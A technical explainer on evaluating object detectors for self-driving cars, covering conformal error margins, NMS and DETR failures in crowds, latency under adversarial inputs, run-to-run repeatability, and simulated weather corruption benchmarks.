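With 99 held-out boxes and α = 0.1, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 12 pixels, the true left edge of a new box will be within 12 pixels of the predicted one at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the detector is bad, though the margin will then be wide.

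A box has four sides, and any of them can fall outside its margin. To cover the whole box 90% of the time, the usual correction divides α by four, from 0.1 to 0.025 for each side. The margin then becomes the 98th smallest of 99 errors.

In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) tested such margins on KITTI, BDD100K and CODA, a set of unusual road scenes. They used α = 0.1 for each side, which guarantees coverage of the whole box only 60% of the time. The enlarged boxes covered the whole true box 75% of the time on KITTI, 74% on BDD100K and 72% on CODA.

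A fixed margin is too wide for clear objects and may be too narrow for blurred ones. Ries and colleagues therefore trained the detector to estimate its own error for each side of the box and scaled the margin by that estimate. On KITTI, this raised the average IoU between the enlarged box and the true one from 75% to 80%, while coverage fell from 75% to 72%.

The guarantee assumes that the held-out boxes and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A margin calculated from images of dry summer streets therefore has no guarantee in snow. The CODA result doesn't test this, because Ries and colleagues calculated the CODA margins from CODA images, although the detector had been trained on BDD100K. The guarantee is also an average, so coverage could be 90% overall but only 60% for pedestrians beyond 50 metres.

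These margins also don't account for objects that the detector missed. If it finds 60 of 100 pedestrians and the margins cover 54 of those, coverage is 90%, but 46 of the 100 pedestrians have no box that covers them.

### Putting a limit on misses

A related method, conformal risk control, includes missed objects by adjusting the threshold instead of the box. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, calculate the share of objects missed in each of n held-out images. They then choose the highest threshold for which

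n/(n + 1) × average share missed + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 200 held-out images and a limit of 20%, the average on those images can be at most 19.6%. The 0.4-point margin allows for the chance that the next image is worse.

They applied this to a large YOLOv8 on DAWN, a set of traffic photographs taken in bad weather. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog, above the 20% limit. Separate thresholds kept misses at about 19% in every kind of weather but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On BDD100K, with a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Lowering the threshold enough to meet the limit produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any planner to use.

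Between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box even at a score threshold of 0.001. No threshold can bring the miss rate below that level, so meeting a stricter limit requires a better detector or another sensor.

Taylor and colleagues also let the engineer state how many false alarms, λ, are worth accepting to avoid one miss. If the scores are calibrated, the best rule is to keep a box when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

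The threshold is 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.09 for λ = 10. Calibration matters most at low thresholds like 0.09. In DAWN's foggy images, 17% of the boxes with recalibrated scores near 0.09 were real objects, so the scores were still too low and the rule discarded boxes it should have kept.

### A threshold for each class and distance

The methods so far set thresholds by class or by weather. Thresholds should also vary with distance, because missing a nearby object is usually more dangerous than missing a distant one. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) lets calibration depend on a box's position in the image, which is a step towards accounting for distance. The following procedure extends these methods to distance bands, such as 0–20, 20–40 and 40–80 metres for pedestrians.

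1. Fix the weights, image size, output head and export settings, and keep every box down to a very low score.
2. Collect annotated drives that played no part in training. Split them by drive into one set for recalibration, one for choosing thresholds and one for the final check.
3. For each class and distance band, write down the largest acceptable share of misses and the number of false alarms the planner can tolerate. Do this before looking at any results.
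4. Fit a recalibration curve for each class, then make a reliability table for each band. If near and far boxes with the same score have clearly different precision, fit separate curves.
5. In each band, choose the highest threshold that meets the limit on misses, using the conformal formula.
6. Count the false alarms at that threshold. If there are too many, record that the detector can't meet both limits, and don't quietly raise the threshold.
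7. Repeat the measurements on the final set, separately for day, night and each kind of weather.

Strict limits need a lot of data. For a limit of 1%, the formula requires at least 99 images even if the detector misses nobody. With 500 images and a limit of 2%, the measured average may be at most 1.8%. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 500 frames from one drive don't count as 500 images. An engineer can take one frame per encounter.

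At run time, the software has to choose the threshold from the predicted class and estimated distance, because the true values aren't available. If it classifies a pedestrian at 18 metres as a cyclist at 25 metres, it applies the wrong threshold. The test in step 5 should therefore run the car's selection code and count each miss under the object's true class and distance. A camera detector that outputs only 2D boxes also needs a distance estimate from LiDAR or the size of the box, and the test should include errors in that estimate.

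## Testing for missed people in crowds

Lowering the confidence threshold can recover a person the detector scored too low, but not a person whose box non-maximum suppression (NMS) deleted as a duplicate. This risk is greatest in crowds, where the boxes of different people overlap.

### Two pedestrians, three boxes

Suppose person B stands partly behind person A, and the detector outputs three pedestrian boxes. Positions are in pixels from the top left corner of the image.

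| Box | Left | Right | Top | Bottom | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 460 | 200 | 350 | 0.95 |
| B | 412 | 468 | 204 | 344 | 0.80 |
| Duplicate of A | 386 | 446 | 200 | 350 | 0.70 |

Boxes A and B are both correct. They overlap by 48 × 140 = 6,720 square pixels, and their union is 9,000 + 7,840 − 6,720 = 10,120, so their IoU is 0.66. The duplicate has an IoU of 0.62 with A and 0.39 with B.

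| NMS limit | Boxes kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | B is missing |
| 0.65 | A and the duplicate | B is missing and A appears twice |
| 0.7 | All three | Both people found, but A appears twice |

No limit gives the right answer, because B overlaps A more than the duplicate does.

If one person walks past another at 1.4 metres per second, two equal boxes 60 centimetres wide have an IoU above 0.5 for only about 0.3 seconds, and a tracker can bridge a missed detection that short. Two people crossing the road side by side may overlap in the camera's view the whole way, so the detector may miss one of them throughout. The car will probably brake for the detected person, which protects the missed person too. When the two separate, the missed person is in danger because the tracker has no history for them.

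### Varying the limit on real crowds

*CrowdHuman* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) is the usual benchmark for detecting people in crowds. It has 24,370 images from web searches, with about 23 people in each. The annotators drew boxes around whole bodies, including the hidden parts. Images average 2.4 pairs of people whose boxes overlap with an IoU above 0.5, compared with 0.32 in CityPersons, a set of street images filmed from a car.

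Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Detection in Crowded Scenes*, tried different limits on a Faster R-CNN with a feature pyramid. They averaged the miss rate in the same way as the Caltech pedestrian tests of Faster R-CNN.

| NMS limit | AP | Miss rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 72.3 | 48.5 |
| 0.4 | 80.7 | 44.6 |
| 0.5 | 85.8 | 42.9 |
| 0.6 | 88.1 | 45.4 |
| 0.7 | 87.1 | 56.5 |
| 0.8 | 82.8 | 68.5 |

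AP is best with the limit at 0.6, but the miss rate is best at 0.5. AP hardly penalises duplicates with low scores, so an engineer who tunes the limit by AP may let too many of them through.

A detector can have high overall recall and still miss many people in crowds. On CityPersons, with an NMS limit of 0.5, the detector found 91% of all the people but only 64 of the 108 whose boxes overlapped another person's by more than 0.5. Some of the other 44 were probably too well hidden to detect, so NMS may not have caused all of the misses.

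### Soft-NMS and other repairs

Soft-NMS, which Bodla and colleagues proposed, lowers the score of an overlapping box instead of deleting the box:

new score = old score × exp(−IoU² / σ)

They set σ to 0.5. In the example, box A lowers B's score from 0.80 to 0.33 and the duplicate's from 0.70 to 0.32. B now has the next highest score, so it lowers the duplicate's again, to 0.24. A confidence threshold of 0.3 then keeps B and removes the duplicate, but a threshold of 0.5 also removes B, as ordinary NMS would.

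Soft-NMS needs no retraining. It raised Faster R-CNN's AP on COCO from 24.4 to 25.5, and R-FCN, another two-stage detector, gained 3 to 6 points on herd animals such as zebras and sheep. On CrowdHuman, Chu and colleagues found that it raised AP from 85.8 to 88.2 but left the miss rate unchanged at 42.9%. At a confidence threshold of 0.7, it found 65% of the people in close pairs and no more people overall than ordinary NMS. The gain in AP came from low-scoring boxes that a car using that threshold would discard.

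Soft-NMS also changes what a score means. It lowers B's score to 0.33 because B is close to A, not because B is a less certain detection, so an engineer who adopts Soft-NMS needs to recalibrate the scores and choose new thresholds.

Chu and colleagues' solution lets each proposal predict two people. Set NMS, their version of suppression, never removes a box for overlapping another from the same proposal. With a small extra network to remove false detections, this raised AP on CrowdHuman to 90.7 and lowered the miss rate to 41.4%. On CityPersons, the detector found 96 of the 108 people in close pairs, up from 64. It could still miss someone when three people stood close together, but Shao and colleagues found only 0.03 such groups per CrowdHuman image at an IoU above 0.5.

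### Why boxes seen from above overlap less

Camera boxes overlap because an image flattens depth. B's box is 7% shorter than A's, so if they are equally tall and A is 15 metres from the camera, B is about 16.1 metres away. Seen from above, pedestrian boxes 80 centimetres long would be 27 centimetres apart. Their IoU is zero, so PointPillars keeps both, and so does PV-RCNN, even with its much stricter limit on overlap.

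An adult carrying a child occupies the same patch of ground as the child, so a strict overlap limit may delete one of their boxes. A duplicate pedestrian box can also land 90 centimetres from the original without touching it, in which case no overlap limit will remove it.

The view from above doesn't make hidden people easier to detect, either. *CrowdQuery* (Dähling, Krebs and Zöllner, 2025) reports that its camera-based 3D detector found 74% of fully visible people in STCrowd, a set of crowded scenes, but only 58% of those more than half hidden. The paper says it is still unclear how badly crowds affect 3D detectors, because few 3D datasets contain any.

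### When queries compete for people

DETR has no overlap limit, but it can still miss people in crowds. In *DETR for Crowd Pedestrian Detection*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2020) trained three detectors on CrowdHuman. Faster R-CNN had a miss rate of 50.4%, Deformable DETR 54.0% and the original DETR 80.6%.

They traced Deformable DETR's errors partly to its queries, which start out spread evenly over the image while people cluster in parts of it. Some people ended up without a query while others had more than three. The queries also took features from the wrong person. About 35% of the positions they sampled lay outside their own person's box, and 70% of those, or roughly a quarter of all sampled positions, were on a neighbour. This could lead the network to merge two people into one box.

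Increasing the number of queries from 400 to 1,000 cut the miss rate to 49.4%. Letting queries exchange information only with their 100 nearest neighbours, in three of the decoder layers, cut it further, to 47.3%.

The number of queries is also a poor guide to how many objects a detector can find. Carion and colleagues filled a 10 × 10 grid with copies of one object and hid some of them at random. DETR, with 100 queries, found every copy when up to 50 were visible. Beyond that it missed more and more, and with all 100 visible it found only about 30. The copies didn't overlap, so suppression of close neighbours can't easily explain the result. Carion and colleagues suggest that DETR missed copies because the images were too unlike its training data. An assessor who only checks that a street never contains more than 100 objects could miss this failure.

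### Transformers on crowd benchmarks

Transformer detectors can also make the opposite error. In *Progressive End-to-End Object Detection in Crowded Scenes*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that these detectors tend to output several boxes for one person in a crowd. The paper's method accepts every box that scores at least 0.7, then gives the remaining queries information about nearby accepted boxes so that the network can lower the scores of duplicates.

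The table combines their CrowdHuman results with those of Dähling and colleagues. "One-to-one" stands for DETR's kind of matching in training.

| Detector | Duplicate removal | AP | Miss rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | NMS | 85.3 | 55.1 |
| Faster R-CNN with feature pyramid | NMS | 85.8 | 42.9 |
| The same, two people per proposal | Set NMS | 90.7 | 41.4 |
| DETR, 100 queries | One-to-one | 75.9 | 73.2 |
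| Deformable DETR, 1,000 queries | One-to-one | 91.5 | 43.7 |
| The same, with Zheng and colleagues' repair | One-to-one | 92.1 | 41.5 |
| DDQ | NMS on queries, and one-to-one | 93.8 | 39.7 |
| CrowdQuery added to DDQ | NMS on queries, and one-to-one | 94.0 | 39.0 |

Deformable DETR scores almost six points higher in AP than Faster R-CNN, but its miss rate is slightly worse. The miss rate is closer to what matters in a car, because it is measured at low false-alarm rates and a car can't tolerate many false alarms.

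DDQ, a transformer detector from 2023, applies NMS to its queries after each decoder layer. CrowdQuery adds a predicted map of crowd density to guide the queries. The two best results in the table therefore come from transformers that reintroduce NMS.

On STCrowd, Deformable DETR and Chu and colleagues' detector both scored 89.6 AP, but Deformable DETR's miss rate was 39.5% and the other detector's was 30.7%. Dähling and colleagues conclude that query-based detectors have worse miss rates than box-based ones. Their evidence is thin, because they report a miss rate for only one box-based detector, which Chu and colleagues designed for crowds.

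Training also changes the ranking. Faster R-CNN with a feature pyramid had a miss rate of 50.4% in Lin and colleagues' tests and 42.9% in Chu and colleagues' tests. *Selecting Learnable Training Samples is All DETRs Need in Crowded Pedestrian Detection* (2023) lowered Deformable DETR's miss rate from 44.6% to 42.0% by changing which predictions it learned from. Both differences are larger than the 0.8-point gap between Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR in the table.

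CrowdHuman includes parties and sports as well as streets. On CityPersons, Zheng and colleagues measured miss rates of 9.8% for Faster R-CNN with NMS, 9.4% for Deformable DETR and 7.8% for Deformable DETR with their repair. These results give little reason to choose a detector for road crowds by its design family alone.

### Tracing a missing person

If the software logs what NMS does, an engineer can see that it deleted box B because B overlapped box A with an IoU of 0.66, above the limit of 0.5. Rerunning NMS on the saved boxes with a limit of 0.7 brings B back without running the network again. This only works if the car saves the boxes from before suppression, and an exported model with NMS built in may output only the boxes it kept.

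With DETR, the engineer can save the boxes and scores of all 100 queries and might find a well-placed box on B with a score of 0.05. The network may have failed to recognise B, or it may have treated the box as a duplicate of A. DETR has no rule that the engineer could inspect to tell which happened.

DETR's training applies the loss after every decoder layer, so the engineer can also read the scores layer by layer. If B's score falls from 0.6 after the second layer to 0.05 after the sixth, other queries may have suppressed it, or the additional image features taken in by the later layers could have lowered it. The engineer can test for suppression more directly by blocking attention between the two queries and rerunning the decoder, though the network was never trained with that attention blocked.

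An engineer can change an NMS limit and replay old recordings within hours. Correcting suppression that a model has learned usually requires retraining, which can also change other detections. NMS failures can still be common even though they are easy to trace, as the 44 people missed on CityPersons show.

### A test with pairs of people

Ordinary road datasets contain few close pairs. Shao and colleagues add that annotators often mark a dense group as a region to ignore, which leaves the people in it out of the score. An engineer therefore needs to create test pairs. For two boxes of equal size and height, each w pixels wide, moving one sideways by s pixels gives

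IoU = (w − s) / (w + s)

With boxes 60 pixels wide, a shift of 20 pixels gives an IoU of 0.5 and a shift of about 11 gives 0.7.

1. Paste cut-out images of people into road scenes so that their full-body boxes overlap with IoUs from 0 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1. Film some real pairs on a closed track to check that the pasting itself doesn't affect the results.
2. For each pair, make a control image in which a board of the same shape as the front person hides the same part of the person behind. If the detector finds someone behind the board but not behind another person, the hidden body parts alone can't explain the miss.
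3. Run the car's own software with its actual output head, NMS limit and confidence threshold. Save the boxes from before suppression, or every query's box and score.
4. Match boxes to people one to one, so that a wide box around both people can't count twice.
5. Sort the misses by cause: no box on the person, a score below the threshold, a deletion by NMS, or one box around two people.
6. Plot missed people and duplicate boxes against overlap. For a detector with NMS, replay the saved boxes at several limits.
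7. Add a third person, then build groups of 10, 25, 50 and 100 to find out where the detector starts to miss people because of their number.
8. Film pairs who walk together and then separate, and measure how long the detector takes to report the second person.

If the detector misses nobody in 300 independent pairs of people at a given overlap, the engineer can be 95% confident that its miss rate for such pairs is below about 1%. The test needs many different people, in varied clothing and at different distances, because pasting the same two people into 300 streets doesn't give 300 independent pairs.

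## Checking running time and repeatability

A detector that takes 33 milliseconds on each of 99 frames and 200 milliseconds on the hundredth averages less than 35 milliseconds per frame. At ten frames a second, a slow frame comes about every ten seconds, and the car keeps moving during the 200 milliseconds it takes to process.

| Speed | Distance in 33 ms | Distance in 200 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0.5 m | 2.8 m |
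| 110 km/h | 1.0 m | 6.1 m |

Timing should start when the sensor begins a scan, not when the network receives the data. *Fast and Modular Autonomy Software for Autonomous Racing Vehicles* (2024) describes a driverless race car that ran PointPillars. Processing took 47 milliseconds on average, but 105 milliseconds passed between the first laser point of a scan and the resulting detection. A car at 110 km/h travels 3.2 metres in those 105 milliseconds.

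The racing team used single sweeps to save time. Merging several sweeps tends to improve accuracy, but *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) reports that merging nine nuScenes frames added 19 milliseconds to the detector's 80.

### Fixed work and work that depends on the scene

For a given input size, much of a detector's computation is the same in every frame, and the rest depends on what the sensors pick up.

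| Detector | Fixed work | Work that varies | Limit on the varying work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Backbone and proposal network | Proposals, final boxes and NMS | 300 proposals in the second network |
| YOLO with NMS | The whole network | Candidates that enter NMS | 8,400 slots at 640 × 640 pixels |
| YOLO, one-to-one head | The whole network | Almost none | 300 boxes |
| PointPillars | Backbone and detection head | Sorting points into pillars, NMS | Caps on pillars and points |
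| PV-RCNN | Detection head on the map seen from above | Occupied voxels, keypoint sampling, NMS | 2,048 keypoints and 100 proposals |
| DETR | The whole network | Almost none | 100 queries |

Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, timed several camera detectors on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and vehicles. The correlation between processing time after the main network and the number of detected objects was 0.98 in Faster R-CNN, but only 0.43 in YOLOv3.

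They conclude that running time varies less for single-stage detectors than for two-stage ones, which is true in milliseconds but not relative to each detector's average time. The gap between the fastest and slowest frame was 57 ms for YOLOv3 and 128 ms for Faster R-CNN, but Faster R-CNN was also much slower overall, and both gaps were about a third of the detector's average time. SSD, another single-stage detector, had a gap of almost half its average.

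A shorter running time is not always an improvement. When Liu and colleagues added simulated rain to the images, Faster R-CNN's average time per frame fell from 321 milliseconds to 309 in the heaviest rain because the detector proposed fewer objects.

Lang and colleagues report that PointPillars takes 16.2 milliseconds per scan, including 7.7 for the backbone and detection head and 2.7 for sorting the points into pillars. Sorting time grows in proportion to the number of points. The KITTI timing used about a tenth of each scan, so sorting a full scan with the same code could take up to 27 milliseconds.

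PV-RCNN's sparse convolutions skip empty voxels, so a street full of parked cars and hedges takes longer than an open road. Soyyigit, Yao and Yun (2024), in *VALO*, predict the running time of such detectors as

T = T_sparse + T_dense + T_post

The time for the sparse layers, T_sparse, depends on the number of occupied voxels. The time for the dense layers, T_dense, is fixed for a given area, and T_post, the time for steps such as non-maximum suppression (NMS), was nearly constant in the tests. The software has the count of voxels entering the first block of layers, but it has to estimate the counts for later blocks from previous scans.

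*VALO* uses this prediction to meet a deadline. It divides the scene into vertical regions and processes as many as time allows, taking them in turn. In one example, processing all four regions would take 170 milliseconds and the deadline is 140 milliseconds, so the detector processes three in 130 milliseconds. For the fourth, the software moves earlier detections to where the objects should be by now. This limits the delay, but the detector can't find a pedestrian who has just stepped into the skipped region until that region's next turn.

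### The quadratic cost of non-maximum suppression

NMS compares boxes in pairs, so twice as many candidates can mean four times as many comparisons. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, approximate its running time as

T = T_base if C ≤ N

T = a × C² if C > N

where C is the number of candidate boxes that pass the confidence threshold, and T_base, N and a depend on the chip and the software. Below N, fixed overheads dominate and the time hardly changes. Ordinary images usually stay in this range, which is why average timings make NMS look cheap.

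The number of boxes that NMS keeps affects running time much less. With the number of candidates held constant, keeping every box took only about twice as long as keeping one.

*Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds that the bottleneck depends on the hardware. Overlap calculations take most of the time on small embedded chips, while moving data between the graphics chip and the main processor takes most of the time on desktop graphics cards. A timing curve from a workstation therefore can't simply be scaled to a car's chip.

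### Images made to slow a detector down

Chen and colleagues altered photographs to make YOLOv5 produce thousands of false candidates. On a Jetson NX, the small version, YOLOv5s, normally took 16.4 milliseconds per image. It took about 13 times as long on the altered images, or roughly 213 milliseconds, and most of them produced more than 20,000 of a possible 25,200 candidates.

These figures imply that NMS takes about 0.4 milliseconds for 1,000 candidates, with running time growing as the square of their number. At that rate, a system processing 30 frames per second, with 33.3 milliseconds per frame, could handle about 6,500 candidates. In the worst case, NMS would take 28 milliseconds for a detector with 8,400 slots and 254 milliseconds for one with 25,200, or nine times as long for three times as many slots.

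Laser detectors can slow down in the same way. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *SlowLiDAR*, moved points in KITTI scans or added up to 3% more. PointPillars then took 2.9 to 4.1 times as long, mostly because NMS had more candidates to process. *VALO*'s assumption that NMS takes constant time therefore holds for ordinary scans but not for manipulated ones. *SlowLiDAR* doesn't test PV-RCNN, but it reports that such attacks could do little to slow detectors that work directly on points, because these detectors have low proposal limits.

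*Latency NMS Attacks* (2025) retested four of these attacks on camera detectors and calls them "just fantasy" in their current form. They didn't work on other YOLO versions, and the delays they caused stayed within the limits the paper set for software later in the pipeline.

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, accept much of this criticism but question how far it goes. The retest's conclusion about hardware came from separate NMS timings, not from timing every attack on every chip. Its limits ranged from 100 to 500 milliseconds when NMS ran on a graphics chip, and a car at 110 km/h travels 15 metres in half a second. With NMS on an ordinary processor, YOLOv5 could take as long as two seconds, while YOLOv8, with fewer slots, stayed under half a second.

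They also warn that Ultralytics software's default limit of 300 reported boxes doesn't limit the time NMS takes, because the software applies it after NMS has processed all the candidates. Lowering the limit to 10 gives the tracker fewer boxes to process but doesn't speed up NMS. To bound NMS time, an engineer has to limit the number of boxes that enter it.

### Without NMS, the tracker slows down instead

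YOLO26's one-to-one head and RT-DETR don't need NMS, so false boxes should not slow them down. In a study from September 2026, Gu and colleagues tested this on a Jetson AGX Orin, using KITTI recordings and detectors converted to 16-bit precision. They changed each pixel's brightness by at most 8 on a 0–255 scale, and by up to 32 in a harsher test.

The detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal in every test. But the disturbed images produced many false boxes, which gave the tracker more work because it compares every box with every object it is already following. False objects also stay in the tracker's memory for up to 30 frames, which adds work in later frames.

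The table shows how much longer detection and tracking together took with the ByteTrack tracker, and how often they missed a 33-millisecond deadline.

| Detector | Small disturbance | Missed | Large disturbance | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, smallest version | 1.47 times | 0% | 6.90 times | 62% |
| YOLO26, smallest version | 1.18 times | 0% | 3.10 times | 0% |
| RT-DETR-L | 1.09 times | 0% | 1.90 times | 26% |

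Under the large disturbance, RT-DETR-L slowed down less than YOLO26 but missed more deadlines, because it is a bigger model and had less time to spare. A safety assessor should therefore ask for times in milliseconds as well as the slowdown.

The choice of tracker mattered as much as the choice of detector. With YOLOv10 and a tracker called OC-SORT, the large disturbance made the pipeline 13.5 times slower, and it missed every deadline. RT-DETR-L with BoT-SORT, a tracker that also corrects for camera movement, was too slow for 30 frames per second. It missed 70% of deadlines even when a weak disturbance added only 1% to the running time.

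The attacker in this study could change the camera's digital images and knew the exact detector. Random noise of the same strength did not add boxes, though Gu and colleagues checked this on only six frames. Many of the false boxes were chairs and umbrellas, which a driving system could discard before tracking. But the detector also produces more boxes when it sees a real crowd, so the tracker needs a timing test even if nobody attacks the car.

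### What a limit on the tracker's input costs

Gu and colleagues then passed only the highest-scoring boxes to the tracker. The table shows the result under the small disturbance and the share of boxes from undisturbed images that still reached the tracker under this limit.

| Detector | Most boxes allowed | Running time | Normal boxes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | No limit | 1.08 times | 100% |
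| RT-DETR-L | 20 | 1.06 times | 70% |
| RT-DETR-L | 10 | 1.01 times | 42% |
| YOLO26 | No limit | 1.17 times | 100% |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 1.10 times | 95% |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 1.03 times | 67% |

The strictest limits nearly restored the normal running time, but for RT-DETR-L the trade-off looks poor. The limit discarded 58% of the normal boxes to save about a millisecond, when the system wasn't missing any deadlines. It would be more useful under the large disturbance, but the study doesn't test it there.

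A limit on the number of boxes also applies regardless of which objects they show, so a discarded box might be a duplicate or a half-hidden pedestrian with a low score. An engineer who needs a limit could set it above the number of boxes in the busiest real scenes and exempt nearby people, though Gu and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit the exemption by creating false pedestrians.

### Why the same frame can give different boxes

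The random sampling in PointPillars and PV-RCNN is the most obvious reason that repeated runs on the same scan can give different results. Fixing the random seed makes a repeated run choose the same points, which helps when investigators replay a crash. Fixing the seed doesn't make the detector stable, because one extra point in a scan can still change the sample.

Results from a graphics chip can differ between runs even without random sampling. The chip splits long sums among many parallel units, and in some operations the order in which they finish varies from run to run. This can change the total because computers round after each addition. In 16-bit arithmetic, for example, numbers just above 2,048 are two apart, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice therefore gives 2,048, whereas adding 1 + 1 first gives 2,050.

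The resulting changes in score are usually tiny, but later steps can magnify them. If the score threshold is 0.35, a drop from 0.3501 to 0.3499 removes a box. If two boxes on the same pedestrian score 0.901 and 0.900, a tiny change can swap their order. NMS then keeps the other box, and if their centres are 10 pixels apart, the reported position moves by 10 pixels. In PV-RCNN, each keypoint depends on those already chosen, so one different choice can change many later ones.

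DETR has fewer steps where a near tie can change the output, because it starts from the same queries every time and doesn't use NMS. RT-DETR chooses its starting queries from the image, so a near tie can change which features it picks. An engineer can see from the design where such changes can start, but has to run the detector repeatedly to find out how often they happen.

A detector exported at lower precision may give perfectly repeatable results and still differ from the model that engineers tested. The failed 16-bit export of D-FINE was easy to notice because it lost almost all its accuracy. A conversion that lowers only the scores of distant cyclists could leave mAP almost unchanged, so engineers should compare the original and exported models box by box. Export software may also choose different calculation routines each time it builds a model, so the car should run the exact file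 that passed the tests.

### Boxes that flicker

Even a perfectly repeatable detector can flicker, because consecutive frames differ. The object may move by a fraction of a cell, the light may change slightly, or a laser beam may just miss an arm.

Suppose a pedestrian's confidence score averages 0.36 and varies from frame to frame with a standard deviation of 0.03. With a threshold of 0.35, the box is missing from 37% of frames. If the variations are independent between frames, then at ten frames per second the box appears or disappears between four and five times a second.

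To reduce the flicker, the software could use two thresholds, reporting the pedestrian once the score reaches 0.40 and stopping only when it falls below 0.30. The box would then appear or disappear about once every three seconds, but the first report would take about a second on average. For a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, that delay may be worse than the flicker.

To compare flicker across detector families, an engineer should run the detectors on the same recordings, with each one's threshold set to give the same number of false alarms. For every real object, the engineer should then measure how often its box appears or disappears, how often its label changes, and how far the box jumps after allowing for the object's true movement.

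### A test of time and repeatability

1. Install the exported model on the car's own chip, with the same software, precision, output head and thresholds as in the car.
2. Lock the clock speeds, run a few frames to warm up, and make sure the timer waits for the graphics chip to finish. Gu and colleagues used 20 warm-up runs. Then repeat the test with the car's normal power settings and a hot chip.
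3. Use recordings of crowds, heavy traffic and full laser scans. Also feed NMS and the tracker artificial boxes up to their limits, because the recordings may not contain the worst case.
4. Run everything that shares the computer. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the standard deviation of YOLOv3's running time was 2% of the average when it ran alone and about 15% when another network competed for the same chip.
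5. Measure from the first sensor reading to the moment the planner receives the tracked objects.
6. Report the median, the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, the maximum and the share of missed deadlines, and plot time against the number of points, candidates and tracked objects.
7. Decide what the car does when a frame is late, such as relying on predicted positions for a fixed time and then slowing down. Test this by delaying frames on purpose.
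8. Run the same recording at least 20 times and compare the boxes. Then shift the images by one pixel or remove 1% of the laser points, and count the boxes that appear, disappear or change label.

A detector running at ten frames per second exceeds its 99th percentile running time about once every ten seconds, so that percentile alone is too weak to support a safety claim. To be 95% confident that fewer than one frame in 100,000 is late, an engineer needs about 300,000 independent frames with none late. That takes more than eight hours of driving, and in practice much longer, because neighbouring frames are too similar to count as independent.

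The longest running time measured in such a test may not be the longest possible. Gu, Gao and colleagues use the term "worst case" only for a maximum established by proof or exhaustive testing. Fixed input sizes and limits on the numbers of candidates, proposals and tracked objects make such a proof easier, but the proof must also cover the chip, the scheduler and every other program that shares them.

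## Testing in bad weather, with sensor faults and on unfamiliar objects

Annotated recordings of heavy snow or a failing laser scanner are rare and expensive to collect. Researchers therefore simulate these conditions in ordinary recordings and keep the original annotations, which produces a test set called a corruption benchmark. They train a detector on unaltered data, then compare its scores on the original and altered recordings.

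### Turning a clear scan into fog

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, apply eight kinds of damage to laser scans, each at three strengths. Fog weakens a laser pulse on its way out and again on its way back. If a surface at distance R returns a pulse of strength i in clear air, its strength in fog is

i × e^(−2αR)

where α measures how dense the fog is. With α = 0.03 per metre, an echo from 10 metres away keeps 55% of its strength, while one from 50 metres keeps only 5%. The droplets also reflect some of the light. If their echo is stronger than the one from the surface, the simulator moves the point to a position in the fog. A distant car therefore loses points, and false points appear in empty air.

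The software simulates other faults with less physical modelling. To imitate vibration, it shifts every point in a KITTI scan at random, typically by 4 to 10 centimetres along each axis. Black cars reflect little laser light, so another setting deletes 75% to 95% of the points on vehicles.

Li and colleagues, who tested eight laser detectors in 2022, also checked whether their simulated weather looked real. They trained one classifier on real snow scans and another on real fog scans, then applied them to simulated data. The snow classifier was right 97% of the time and the fog classifier 93%. These results show that the simulated weather is recognisable, but not that it harms a detector as much as real weather would. Real rain changed the scans too little for a classifier to recognise, so the team compared simulated and real rain by eye.

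### Do two-stage detectors lose more?

Li and colleagues applied 25 kinds of damage to KITTI scans at five strengths and measured AP for cars. The three single-stage detectors lost an average of 10.66 points, and the five two-stage detectors lost an average of 11.21. They suggest that damaged scans produce poor proposals, which then mislead the second stage.

The gap of 0.55 points is small compared with the spread among the two-stage detectors, whose losses ranged from 10.09 points (CenterPoint, the smallest loss of all eight detectors) to 12.21 (BtcDet). The detector VoTr allows a closer comparison because it comes in both forms. It lost 10.42 points in its single-stage form and 10.60 in its two-stage form. The two-stage form scored five points higher on both clean and damaged scans.

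A larger loss doesn't always mean a lower final score. PV-RCNN lost more than SECOND, a single-stage voxel detector from 2018, but stayed ahead:

PV-RCNN: 86.77 − 11.49 = 75.28

SECOND: 83.67 − 10.39 = 73.28

The average ranking of the two detectors reverses in snow. In simulated snow, PV-RCNN dropped to 42.5 and SECOND only to 48.8. *Robo3D* reports the same reversal in snow, with SECOND ahead by 54.9 to 52.1. An engineer who expects a lot of snow should therefore look at the snow results separately.

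Across all eight detectors, snow lowered scores by an average of 46 points, and fog by less than 2. Slanting the shapes of cars lowered scores by 40 points, and bending them more irregularly by 35. These averages depend heavily on the strengths chosen for the test. The mildest slant lowered scores by 4 points and the strongest by 78.

The additional errors on slanted cars were mostly badly placed boxes. Correct boxes fell from 44% to 29% of the total, while boxes that overlapped a real car but fitted it badly rose from 10% to 24%. Boxes that touched no real car stayed at 46%. A planner can still brake for a badly placed box, so the 40-point loss probably overstates the danger.

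The rain result is suspicious because scores fell by about 26 points at every rain intensity, even though the classifiers could barely detect the rain. Li and colleagues suggest that the many KITTI lidar points with zero reflectance may cause a fixed drop. If so, the drop reflects this feature of the dataset more than the effect of rain.

### Points lost, share kept and errors left

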